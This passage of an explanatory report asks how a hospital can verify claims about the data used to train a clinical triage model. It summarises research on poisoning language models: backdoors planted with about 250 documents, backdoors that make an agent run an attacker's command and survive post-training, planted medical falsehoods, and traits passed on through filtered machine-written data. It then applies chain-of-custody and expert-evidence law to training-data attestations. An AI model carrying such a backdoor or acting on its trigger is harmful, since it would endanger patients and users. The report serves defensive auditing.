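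Hashes also don't protect against material that was already on a page when the maintainer first saved it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines one route for such material, public comment sections. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages sampled from the web archive Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for poor-quality pages. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a recent training corpus. The estimate depends on the filters of one open pipeline, and stricter filters would let less through.

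Whether the attacker bought a domain or planted a comment, the developer could truthfully attest that it had not altered the data since downloading it.

### How little poisoned text is enough

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that the number of poisoned documents mattered and their share of the training data hardly did. Until then, researchers had usually described the danger as a percentage of the training data. If that were right, large models would be safer, because a fixed percentage of a vast dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

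They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, or weights). The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, as is normal. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the text to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. This backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. To separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

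The backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

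Gibberish is much less dangerous than a hidden instruction to give bad advice. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

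A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a more harmful backdoor survives post-training. They planted one that made a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer, then put the model through a full course of clean post-training. In their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the backdoor still worked in 92.7% of cases when the trigger was text that could occur in a user's ordinary request, and in 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Both rates count an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts.

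These results used far more poison than the 250 documents, which came to about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues made 0.1% of the pretraining text malicious, or about 100 million tokens. They also tried 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still sometimes ran the command. That amount is close to the 250 documents, so the two studies together suggest that a few hundred documents might be enough for a lasting backdoor. The evidence is thin, though, because each of the low-dose results comes from a single training run.

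The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training. Hu and colleagues found that the attack became more successful as models grew. Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference for one company over another and found the reverse. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while a model with about 700 million parameters kept less than 15%. Their models were mostly smaller than Hu's, and a general preference may be easier to train away than a response to one specific trigger. Neither study tested models as large as current commercial ones.

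For a buyer, the most worrying result is that ordinary tests did not detect the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The hospital's acceptance test would reveal a backdoor only if one of its cases happened to contain the trigger.

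In the hospital's case, the 3,000 undeclared notes from a fourth clinic are twelve times as many documents as the 250 in the pretraining study. The comparison is rough because triage notes are much shorter than those documents, but it still shows that a supplier may be wrong to call an undeclared batch too small to matter.

### False medical facts

False information in training data can affect a model's ordinary answers, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. The models became more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the public tests commonly used to assess medical models. Screening the models' answers against a database of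 established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

This kind of poisoning is easier to notice than a backdoor, since a doctor might spot a wrong dose during ordinary use. But doctors would probably take a single error for a routine language model mistake. Someone would have to collect errors over time and see that they leaned in the same direction before suspecting the training data.

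An attacker can also plant false facts without touching the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how altering 1.1% of a finished model's weights inserted incorrect biomedical facts without degrading its performance on other biomedical tasks. The method was tested on 1,025 facts. If someone did this to the hospital's model between training and delivery, the developer's statements about its data could all be true, and only the binding claim would be false, because the delivered file would no longer be the product of that data alone.

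### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

In all these attacks the harmful text is somewhere in the dataset, so an inspector with unlimited time could in principle find it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a different problem, which they called subliminal learning. It involves training data written by another model, a common and cheap substitute for human writing.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on what remained. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way.

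Gisler and colleagues obtained a similar result with ordinary prose. Their teacher model, instructed to love dolphins, paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points, and by 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect varied between animals and was not statistically significant for owls.

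Reading the data does not help because no single item contains anything objectionable. Statistical checks may not help much either. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from those of an ordinary model. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50. Filtering can add to the problem, because a trait might depend on which examples survive the filter (*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, 2026). An auditor could then approve every remaining example and still miss a pattern across the set.

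*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the effect in the original experiments depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it strongly in one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and more weakly in Gemma 3, but found almost none in Ministral 8B. Some preferences moved in the wrong direction. For example, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for tigers became less likely to name tigers.

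Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit behaviour. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights instead, and it usually faded when the student's instructions during testing differed from those during training. This is some comfort, but LoRA is popular, and a developer adapting a model to 40,000 clinical notes could easily choose it.

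Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a more robust variant in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target such as the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to general questions, and filtered out anything that seemed to refer to the target. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. None of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the transfer, including a filter built with exact knowledge of how the attack worked and a complete rewrite of the data by another model.

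The variant may work partly through faint associations in the wording. A classifier that Draganov and colleagues trained on the poisoned data picked the right source out of five about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, which was not accurate enough to clean the dataset. The variant's success also depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. Most datasets in the experiment consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so a small batch among many honest ones might have little effect.

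Inspectors who cannot find a trait in the data can look for it in the model that wrote the data, called the teacher. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the teacher directly. Draganov and colleagues would combine provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model. Both proposals require a record of which model wrote which examples.

A useful record would include the exact version of the teacher, the instructions it received, and the base model from which it and the student came. The model's name alone would not be enough, because the teacher in the owl experiment differed from an ordinary copy of the same model only in its instructions. The EU form requires the teacher's name, and California's law does not require even that. If the hospital's developer attests that clinicians wrote all 40,000 notes when software wrote some of them, the hospital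 will not know there is a teacher to test.

### What the hospital would be exposed to

These findings suggest the following consequences for the hospital if one of the developer's five claims is false. The last column is a judgement about what would happen without a special investigation.

| False claim | What it lets through | Who is hurt | Would anyone notice later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Notes from a clinic that never agreed to share them, or machine-written notes with traits of the model that wrote them | The clinic's patients, and emergency patients if a trait affects triage | Perhaps, if the clinic learns of the use. A hidden trait could pass for ordinary error. |
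| Rights | Text under a licence that was missing, wrong or too narrow | Authors and patients, and the hospital if it has to withdraw the model | Usually only if a rights holder complains, since the model works just as well |
| Integrity | Planted medical errors or a backdoor | Emergency patients and staff | Clinicians might notice repeated errors. A backdoor would stay hidden until its trigger appeared. |
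| Exclusion | Memorised answers to the acceptance test | Patients whose triage depends on a weaker model than the hospital thought it had bought | Probably, if the hospital tests the model again on new cases |
| Binding | Any of the above through undeclared data, or changes made to the file after training | Anyone affected by the model, including people the other four claims were meant to protect | Unlikely, because ordinary tests can give normal results and the records describe a different model |

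## What would chain-of-custody rules demand of a training dataset?

The hospital wants to know whether the 40,000 notes used to train its model are the ones three clinics wrote. Criminal courts face a similar question when a prosecutor produces a bag of powder and says that police took it from the defendant. They can answer it with a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it.

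US courts often accept an incomplete chain of custody, partly because the other side can attack it in front of a jury. If the hospital applied the same lenient test with no opponent to challenge the chain, it would lose the safeguard that makes the test safe. The rules are still a good guide to what a developer should record, especially about the period before anyone has hashed the data.

### A low bar for authenticity

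In evidence law, authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (*Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011) requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. Testimony from one witness who knows the item can be enough. The other side can still object on other grounds, such as the hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as true.

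How much the proponent has to show depends on the claim. A developer that offered a file as "what the clinic sent us on 5 March" would need little more than a delivery record. If it offered the same file as "notes written by the clinic's staff", it would need evidence about how the clinic produces its notes.

The low standard comes from Rule 104, which divides decisions between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions about admissibility, and the Supreme Court has held that the proponent must show the necessary facts are more likely true than not. Rule 104(b) sets a lower test, "sufficient to support a finding", for evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead*, quotes the drafters' example of a letter in which a person, Y, seems to admit something, which has no value as evidence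 unless Y wrote or authorised it. The lower test therefore applies to authenticity.

In August 2026 the federal judiciary published a proposal to rewrite both parts of Rule 104. The advisory committee finds the idea of conditional relevance confusing because all evidence is relevant only if something else is true, as its chair explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Under the new text, judges would ask whether a jury could reasonably find each item of evidence relevant. Rule 104(a) would also expressly state the more-likely-than-not standard. According to the committee's note, which Berman reproduces, the new relevance test is the same as the old "sufficient to support a finding" test, so the standard for authenticating a dataset would probably not change. The comment period ends on 15 February 2027, according to the District Court for the Northern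 Mariana Islands.

The proposal would also let judges draw on common knowledge when they assess relevance. For example, the committee notes that a jury in a farming state would probably know the dangers of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, but a city jury might not. Few juries would know why the date of a web crawl matters, so a party relying on a custody log for training data would have to explain it.

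### Interchangeable items and missing links

Courts ask for more proof of custody when items look alike. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2008), quoting a 1971 decision, observed that "One white pill looks much like any other". An officer who recorded a gun's serial number can identify the gun in court without testimony from everyone who stored it. The UNC School of Government's *Real Evidence*, a guide to North Carolina law, explains that a chain of custody is necessary only when an item has no readily identifiable features. If the item matters because of a test result, a missing chain may make it irrelevant, since the result might have come from a different item.

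For drugs, the New York Court of Appeals expects everyone who handled the item to identify it and testify that its condition did not change, but it warns against extending that requirement to "unreasonable limits". If the circumstances give reasonable assurance that the item is the same and unchanged, a gap in the chain of custody affects how much the evidence counts, not whether the jury may hear it.

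The usual example is *United States v. Howard-Arias* (Sprouse, 1982). The Coast Guard found marijuana on a ship, which sank under tow, and recovered 240 bales. According to Casebriefs, everyone in the chain testified except the agent who took the bales from the Coast Guard to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The appeals court upheld the conviction anyway. Its test is whether the testimony makes it "improbable that the original item had been exchanged with another or otherwise tampered with", and the same court repeated that test in *United States v. Baugh*.

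Under the Howard-Arias test, a gap in custody should count much more against a dataset than a gap of the same length would against 240 bales of marijuana, unless something else rules out a change to the data. Swapping the bales would require a truck and would be hard to do unnoticed, while an engineer can add 3,000 notes to a file with one command and leave no visible trace.

A clinical note with the names removed is more like the white pill than the gun, because nobody at the developer could tell from a note about chest pain which clinic it came from, or whether a clinic wrote it at all. A textbook chapter also called *Real Evidence* describes how courts handle this problem with drugs. If officers put the powder in a lock-sealed envelope and mark and initial it, the powder becomes readily identifiable.

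A hash seals a file in a similar way. If the clinic's hash still matches, the people who handled the file in the meantime, including the equivalent of the missing agent, need not testify. A match would also show that a report on the data, such as a check for duplicates, describes the right file. But a hash can't show what happened to the data before someone computed it, so the dataset needs a full chain of custody for that period, as an unsealed bag of white pills would.

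### Certificates for digital records

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a proponent authenticate evidence by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives an accurate result. The required showing can be minimal. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) summarises United States v. Gafford, in which a woman suspected that someone was stealing her mail. As a test, she posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother, and it arrived. She then posted one to herself and tracked it to Gafford's home. The court accepted her evidence even though she could not explain how the device worked.

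Because such testimony is often a formality, Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a written certificate to replace the witness in some cases. Three kinds of certificate could apply to training data.

Under Rule 902(11), a custodian certifies business records, which an organisation makes routinely, near the time of the events, from the knowledge of someone in a position to know. Clinical notes fit this description well because clinics write them for their own use and rely on them, but archived web pages are a poor fit. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) recounts that the judge at Chelsea Manning's court-martial refused to accept a page from the Wayback Machine, a web archive in San Francisco, as a business record, so the prosecution had to bring the archive's custodian to Maryland.

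The same article describes United States v. Browne, in which the government offered Facebook chats as Facebook's business records. The court accepted them as business records of which accounts had exchanged messages and when, but not of what the messages said, because Facebook neither checked nor relied on the content. By the same reasoning, the operator of a web archive could certify that its crawler received a page from a certain address on a certain day, but not that the site's owner wrote the page.

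Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify that an electronic system produced a record and that the system gives accurate results. This rule would suit a crawler's logs. Rule 902(14) covers copied data, usually verified by comparing hashes. The committee wrote in its 2017 notes that identical hash values "reliably attest to the fact that they are exact duplicates", but that a defendant can still dispute who put the information on the original drive.

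In United States v. Gogic (2025), a drug-trafficking case, a certificate of copying was not enough to get the prosecutors' spreadsheets admitted as evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that the spreadsheets contained encrypted messages intercepted by European police, and that the certificate said the files came from "an electronic storage medium". Defence experts contended that the files were not the raw data and that someone had modified them several times. The judge held that the certificate supported the claim of copying but "does nothing to establish the origins or reliability of that information", and excluded the files unless the government could show more.

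A developer with a perfect copy of an undocumented clinic file would be in the same position. But another judge might be more lenient. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's papers, thinks the Gogic court arguably mistook a question about reliability for one about authenticity.

### The debate over Rule 901(b)(9)

The same confusion has led to a proposal to abolish Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 *Texas Law Review* essay, describes the dispute. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, argues that the provision does not belong among the authentication rules because it concerns whether a whole system works, while the others concern whether a particular item is genuine. He considers whether a system works too important a question for such a low standard. Capra agrees that the wording is a problem but warned the committee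 that abolition could make it harder to authenticate readings from simple machines such as electric scales.

To find out who uses the provision, the essay examined federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Only 19 discussed it, and the proponent had relied on it in just two of those. Nearly all 19 were about computers, phones or location trackers, and none involved scales or blood pressure machines. Thirteen also mentioned a simpler method, testimony from a witness with knowledge.

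The essay still recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now, even though abolishing it looks harmless. The latest draft of the committee's separate Rule 707, on the reliability of AI output, would not cover ordinary computer records. Without Rule 901(b)(9), a lay witness could introduce such records, including a developer's crawl logs and file counts, without anyone having to show that the system that produced them worked. In one of the cases, a court in Mississippi held that data about a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A buyer could fairly make the same complaint about an attestation that gives page counts but does not explain how the developer produced them.

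### Questioning the person who signed

Certificates save money when nobody disputes the facts, but they could hide facts that somebody would dispute. To prevent this, Rule 902 requires the proponent to give written notice before trial and to make the record and the certificate available for inspection. According to the Federal Rules of Evidence notes, the other side may need to hire a forensic expert, which affects how much notice is fair.

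The Constitution also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not prove a substance was cocaine with sworn laboratory certificates alone, because the defendant was entitled to question the analysts. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), a second expert testified in place of the analyst who wrote the report. According to Furman, the Court held that an expert who discloses an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury violates the defendant's right. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on the report without disclosing it, though most have said no.

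Courts have held since Melendez-Diaz that this right does not require someone who merely certifies a record as authentic to appear. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* gives the example of a machine that tests for heroin. A certificate can authenticate the machine's printout, but a chemist who writes an opinion that the sample contained heroin must testify. The article warns against using certificates as a "Trojan Horse" to bring in a witness's interpretation.

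An attestation about training data can easily combine checkable facts and people's conclusions under one signature. "This file has the same hash as the one we received" needs no cross-examination, because anyone with the file can check it. "Clinicians wrote all 40,000 notes" is a conclusion, and the hospital should be able to ask the person who reached it how they did so. Questioning a sales director who had read the data team's report would not be enough.

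### When the paperwork looked complete

The certificates in Melendez-Diaz came from a Massachusetts state laboratory in Boston where the chemist Annie Dookhan worked from 2003 to 2012. Dookhan later admitted that she had identified some drug samples by sight and recorded them as tested. In 2011 she took 90 samples from the evidence store without signing them out, then forged a colleague's initials in the logbook to hide this. Defence lawyers could question her after 2009, and she testified in many trials, but cross-examination did not expose her.

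In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 cases connected to Dookhan. Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state laboratory in Amherst, had meanwhile been taking drugs from the laboratory's supplies and police samples. Together, the two scandals led to more than 35,000 dismissals. The state legislature created a board to oversee forensic laboratories in 2018.

Dookhan signed for work she had not done. She reported far more tests than her colleagues, which was a clue, but her supervisors took it for diligence. Custody logs for training data should therefore record how long each check took and what it involved. If the log showed that one person had approved 14,000 clinical notes in an hour, the hospital would know that nobody had read them.

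Yvonne Woods analysed DNA for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation for 29 years. In 2023 an intern working on a research project noticed that data was missing from one of her cases. The bureau's review found that Woods had deleted and altered test data and left facts out of her case records, though it did not find that she had invented DNA matches. The number of affected cases eventually passed 1,000, and in January 2025 prosecutors charged her with 102 felonies. Later that year Colorado passed a law requiring laboratory staff to report suspected misconduct and requiring notice to affected defendants.

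A custody form can accurately record a swab's arrival at and departure from a laboratory without showing what an analyst deleted in between. Filtering a dataset creates the same opportunity for undetected deletions. An entry such as "low-quality notes removed" would look complete even if the engineer had removed every note that recorded a missed diagnosis. An auditor would need both the original and filtered files to check the entry.

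The British Post Office scandal began with faulty records at the source. Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system showed branch shortfalls that often did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

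Parliament had made these cases easier to bring by repealing a 1984 law that required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. After the repeal, courts in England and Wales presumed that the computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing the Horizon convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

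A hash of Horizon's accounts would only have made later changes to the false figures detectable. Similarly, a clinic whose record system attached notes to the wrong patients could export and sign those records in good faith.

### A custody log for two datasets

Suppose the hospital's developer kept logs that took account of these failures. The first of the two logs below covers a corpus that an outside archive collected from the web, one of the developer's four pretraining corpora.

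| Date and handover | What the log records | Hash | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–25 January: the archive's crawler saves pages | Address, time, crawler version, the site's instructions to crawlers, and everything the server sent | First hash, computed for each page as the crawler saves it | Archive's crawl manager |
| 28 January: the archive publishes the collection | List of files, page counts, and any pages removed on request | One for each file and one for the whole list | Archive's crawl manager |
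| 3 February: the developer downloads it | Files taken, and any that did not match or arrive | Recomputed and compared with the archive's list | Developer's data engineer |
| 10 February: the developer extracts and filters the text | Software and settings, counts before and after, time taken, and where the unfiltered copy is | New hash, recorded beside the old one | The engineer who ran the filter and a colleague who checked a sample |
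| 20 April: training software loads the text | Training run, share of the mixture, and number of repeats | Recomputed on loading | Head of training |

The second log follows notes from one of the three clinics.

| Date and handover | What the log records | Hash | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the clinic exports notes from its record system | Search used, dates covered, 14,200 notes, and the agreement that permits their use | First hash, computed as soon as the export finishes | Clinic's records officer |
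| 3 March: the clinic removes names | Software and settings, size of the sample checked by hand, and 14,200 notes remaining | New hash, recorded beside the first | Clinic's privacy officer |
| 5 March: the clinic delivers the file | Time, method, and the number of notes sent and received | Both sides compute it and compare | Clinic's records officer and developer's data engineer |
| 20 March: the developer removes 200 duplicates | How it defined a duplicate, and 14,000 notes remaining | New hash, recorded beside the old one | Developer's data engineer |
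| 2 April: the developer combines the three clinics' files | 14,000 + 12,500 + 13,500 = 40,000 notes | New hash, with the hashes of all three files | The engineer who combined them and a colleague who checked the total |
| 20 April: training software loads the combined file | Training run and number of repeats | Recomputed on loading | Head of training |

Each signature covers only what the signer was in a position to know. Virginia follows a similar principle for drugs. A decision published by the Virginia Courts explains that a laboratory's certificate is evidence of custody from the time the laboratory received the sample until it released it. For a training dataset, the clinic's records officer should sign for what happened at the clinic, and the developer's engineer for the filtering.

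The counts are nearly as useful as the hashes. If the developer had mixed in 3,000 notes from an undeclared fourth clinic on 2 April, the other entries would add up to only 37,000. To hide the gap, someone would have to invent a source for the remaining notes or falsify a clinic's entry, which that clinic's signed copy would contradict. The clinic also has to keep its original export, because an auditor needs that file to check the first hash.

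### Before the first hash

The clinic's log begins on 1 March, but some of the notes may be years older. Staff could have edited them before the log began, a clinician might have pasted in software-drafted text, or the clinic might have padded the export with another clinic's notes. The entry for 1 March would look the same in each case. The log records that an agreement exists, but not whether the clinic had the right to make it or whether patients knew about it.

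For this period, the hospital needs the kind of statement that Rule 902(11) requires for business records. Someone at the clinic would describe who writes the notes, when, in what system, and who can change them later. The clinic could shorten the period by having its system hash each note when the clinician signs it. That would make later edits to future notes detectable, but it wouldn't show whether a clinician had signed a machine's draft as their own.

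For the web corpus, the first hash comes seconds after the crawler receives the page, which looks better than the clinic's record, but the page may already have been online for a decade. Its domain may have changed hands the week before, a stranger may have planted a comment on it that morning, or the site's owner may have copied the text from a book. No records officer can answer for millions of unconnected sites. The log can therefore establish when the archive received the text but usually not who wrote it, and the developer should say so in its attestation rather than let a long list of matching hashes suggest more.

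The logs also end when training software loads the files, so they cannot establish the binding claim.

### A record without an opponent

Rule 901 can safely set a low bar for admitting an item because jurors still decide how much weight to give it. The other side can cross-examine the witnesses and point out gaps in the chain of custody. In New York, judges can tell jurors to consider the length and significance of any gaps, and whether anyone has explained the inconsistencies, according to the New York Courts' *Chain of Custody*.

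A developer can post an attestation on its website without notifying anyone or producing the data, the log or the people who signed it. The patients and authors with the most reason to object may never learn that the attestation concerns them. If the hospital then asks only whether a reasonable person could believe the claim, it is using the courts' test for admitting evidence to decide whether to believe it.

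Horizon showed that having an opponent is not enough if the opponent cannot see the records. Draft Rule 901(c), which Furman's committee wrote for suspected deepfakes, could create a similar problem. A party who claimed that AI had fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the party offering the item have to show that it was more likely genuine than not. This seems fair in a lawsuit, where each side can demand documents from the other. But a hospital that suspected some of its 40,000 notes were machine-written could not get such evidence from a signed summary, so for attestations the developer should have to present evidence first.

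The draft may never become a rule. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with deepfake issues. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the drafts on deepfakes and AI output. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are slowly moving towards shelving the project.

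The hospital does not have to wait for the courts because, unlike a reader of a public summary, it can set conditions before signing a contract. It can refuse to buy the model until the developer provides the full log, lets an examiner bound by confidentiality inspect the original files, and gives the hospital time to question the people who signed the attestations, including the clinic's records officer. These conditions would give the hospital roughly what Rule 902 gives a litigant, but they would not help a smaller clinic that buys the same model on standard terms.

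## When does expert evidence about training data deserve to be heard?

A custody log can show which file a clinic delivered, but not whether clinicians wrote the notes in it. To support the claim that they did, the hospital's developer might run the notes through an in-house audit tool that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote each one. If the developer then attests that the tool found no machine-written notes among the 40,000, the hospital has to decide whether to rely on the tool's result.

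Jurors cannot easily tell a sound method from a confident assertion, so US federal courts now require the party offering an expert to show that the expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the opinion. A buyer can reasonably put the same burden on a developer that makes claims about its training data. The buyer should give weight to a method only if someone has measured its error rate on similar data and the developer used it as it was tested.

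### From Frye to Rule 702

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed a lie-detection test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court upheld that decision in Frye v. United States (1923), holding that a scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field before expert testimony can rely on it.

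The general acceptance test leaves the decision to people who understand the subject, but the result depends on whom the court counts as part of the field. An unsound technique can pass if the court consults only the people who practise it. The test also excludes sound new techniques until enough specialists have taken them up, which makes it a poor guide for claims about training data, since many of the methods are only a few years old.

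The Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts with Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), although some states, including New York, still use it. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. More than 30 published studies of patients had found no such link. The families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of the patient data. The Court held that trial judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. It suggested five things to consider:

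- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether the method has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether it is generally accepted in its field

The Court did not intend a checklist. A judge can ask about error rates without mastering the method, although Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". Similarly, the hospital's lawyer can ask how often the audit tool was wrong about notes whose authors were known without knowing how the tool works.

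In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". A developer would leave such a gap if it searched its data for exact copies of the hospital's test items, found none, and concluded that the model had never seen them, because the search would miss near-duplicates. The Court also told appeals courts to defer to trial judges on these decisions, so two courts can treat the same method differently.

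In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to all experts, including those who rely on technical skill or experience. A tyre expert had blamed a blowout on a manufacturing defect because he found fewer than two of four signs that the owner had misused the tyre. The Court accepted that an expert might learn a lot by inspecting a tyre, but it found no indication that others in the industry used his particular test. A data engineer who says that years of reading clinical notes have taught her to recognise machine-written ones would face the same scrutiny as a statistician.

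Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains these principles. Since December 2023 its text has expressly required the proponent to show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

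The burden already existed, but Furman explains that many courts had treated these requirements as questions of weight, so jurors heard the opinion and decided how far to trust it. A hospital makes a similar mistake if it accepts an unproven audit result and plans to discount it, because it cannot know how much to discount it.

### Valid in general and valid this time

The last two requirements of Rule 702 separate a method from its use in a particular case. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) developed this distinction in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report on methods such as comparing fingerprints or the marks that guns leave on ammunition.

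PCAST called a method foundationally valid if studies had shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate. A method is valid as applied only if the examiner is capable of using it, used it properly in the case, and does not overstate the result. The chemist Annie Dookhan's false drug reports lacked validity as applied because she had not always done the chemical analysis, though the analysis itself was sound.

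For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners many samples whose true source only the researchers know, then count the wrong answers. Fingerprint comparison met this standard, but with more errors than many jurors would expect. PCAST calculated that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 based on an FBI study, and 1 in 18 based on a study from a Florida police laboratory.

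PCAST found only one suitable study of firearms examiners and concluded that their method fell short of foundational validity. In that study, examiners wrongly matched 22 of 2,178 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns, or 1%, but they answered "inconclusive" for another 735. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises the error rate to 22 in 1,443, or 1.5%. PCAST used this higher figure, which it gave as about 1 in 66. A developer could similarly make its audit tool look more accurate by counting every "unsure" as a success.

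Prosecutors and examiners objected strongly. Attorney General Loretta Lynch declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility. The National District Attorneys Association complained that PCAST had disregarded large bodies of research and intruded on a decision that belonged to judges. Firearms examiners argued that PCAST had dismissed many earlier validation studies because they did not fit its preferred design. PCAST asked its critics for studies it had missed, and said in January 2017 that the responses gave it no reason to change its main conclusions. In 2021, the Justice Department denied that only black-box studies of a certain design could establish a method's validity or error rate.

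The objectors were right that an average error rate across many examiners, who know they are taking part in a study, may not match a particular examiner's error rate on a particular bullet. But that is no reason to assume the examiner's own rate is lower. The objection is weaker for software, because a developer can run the same version of an audit tool, with the same settings, on thousands of notes of known origin in an afternoon. The developer therefore has little excuse for not knowing the tool's error rate.

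### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it is unclear whether it would cover an audit tool's report introduced without one. Suppose the hospital sued, and the developer's sales director produced the report in court, knowing only that an engineer had run the tool. A certificate could authenticate the report without showing that the tool was reliable.

The federal judiciary's evidence committee tried to close this gap. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) reports that committee members agreed in November 2024 that AI-generated information should meet the same reliability standards as expert witnesses. In May 2025, they recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment, according to Furman.

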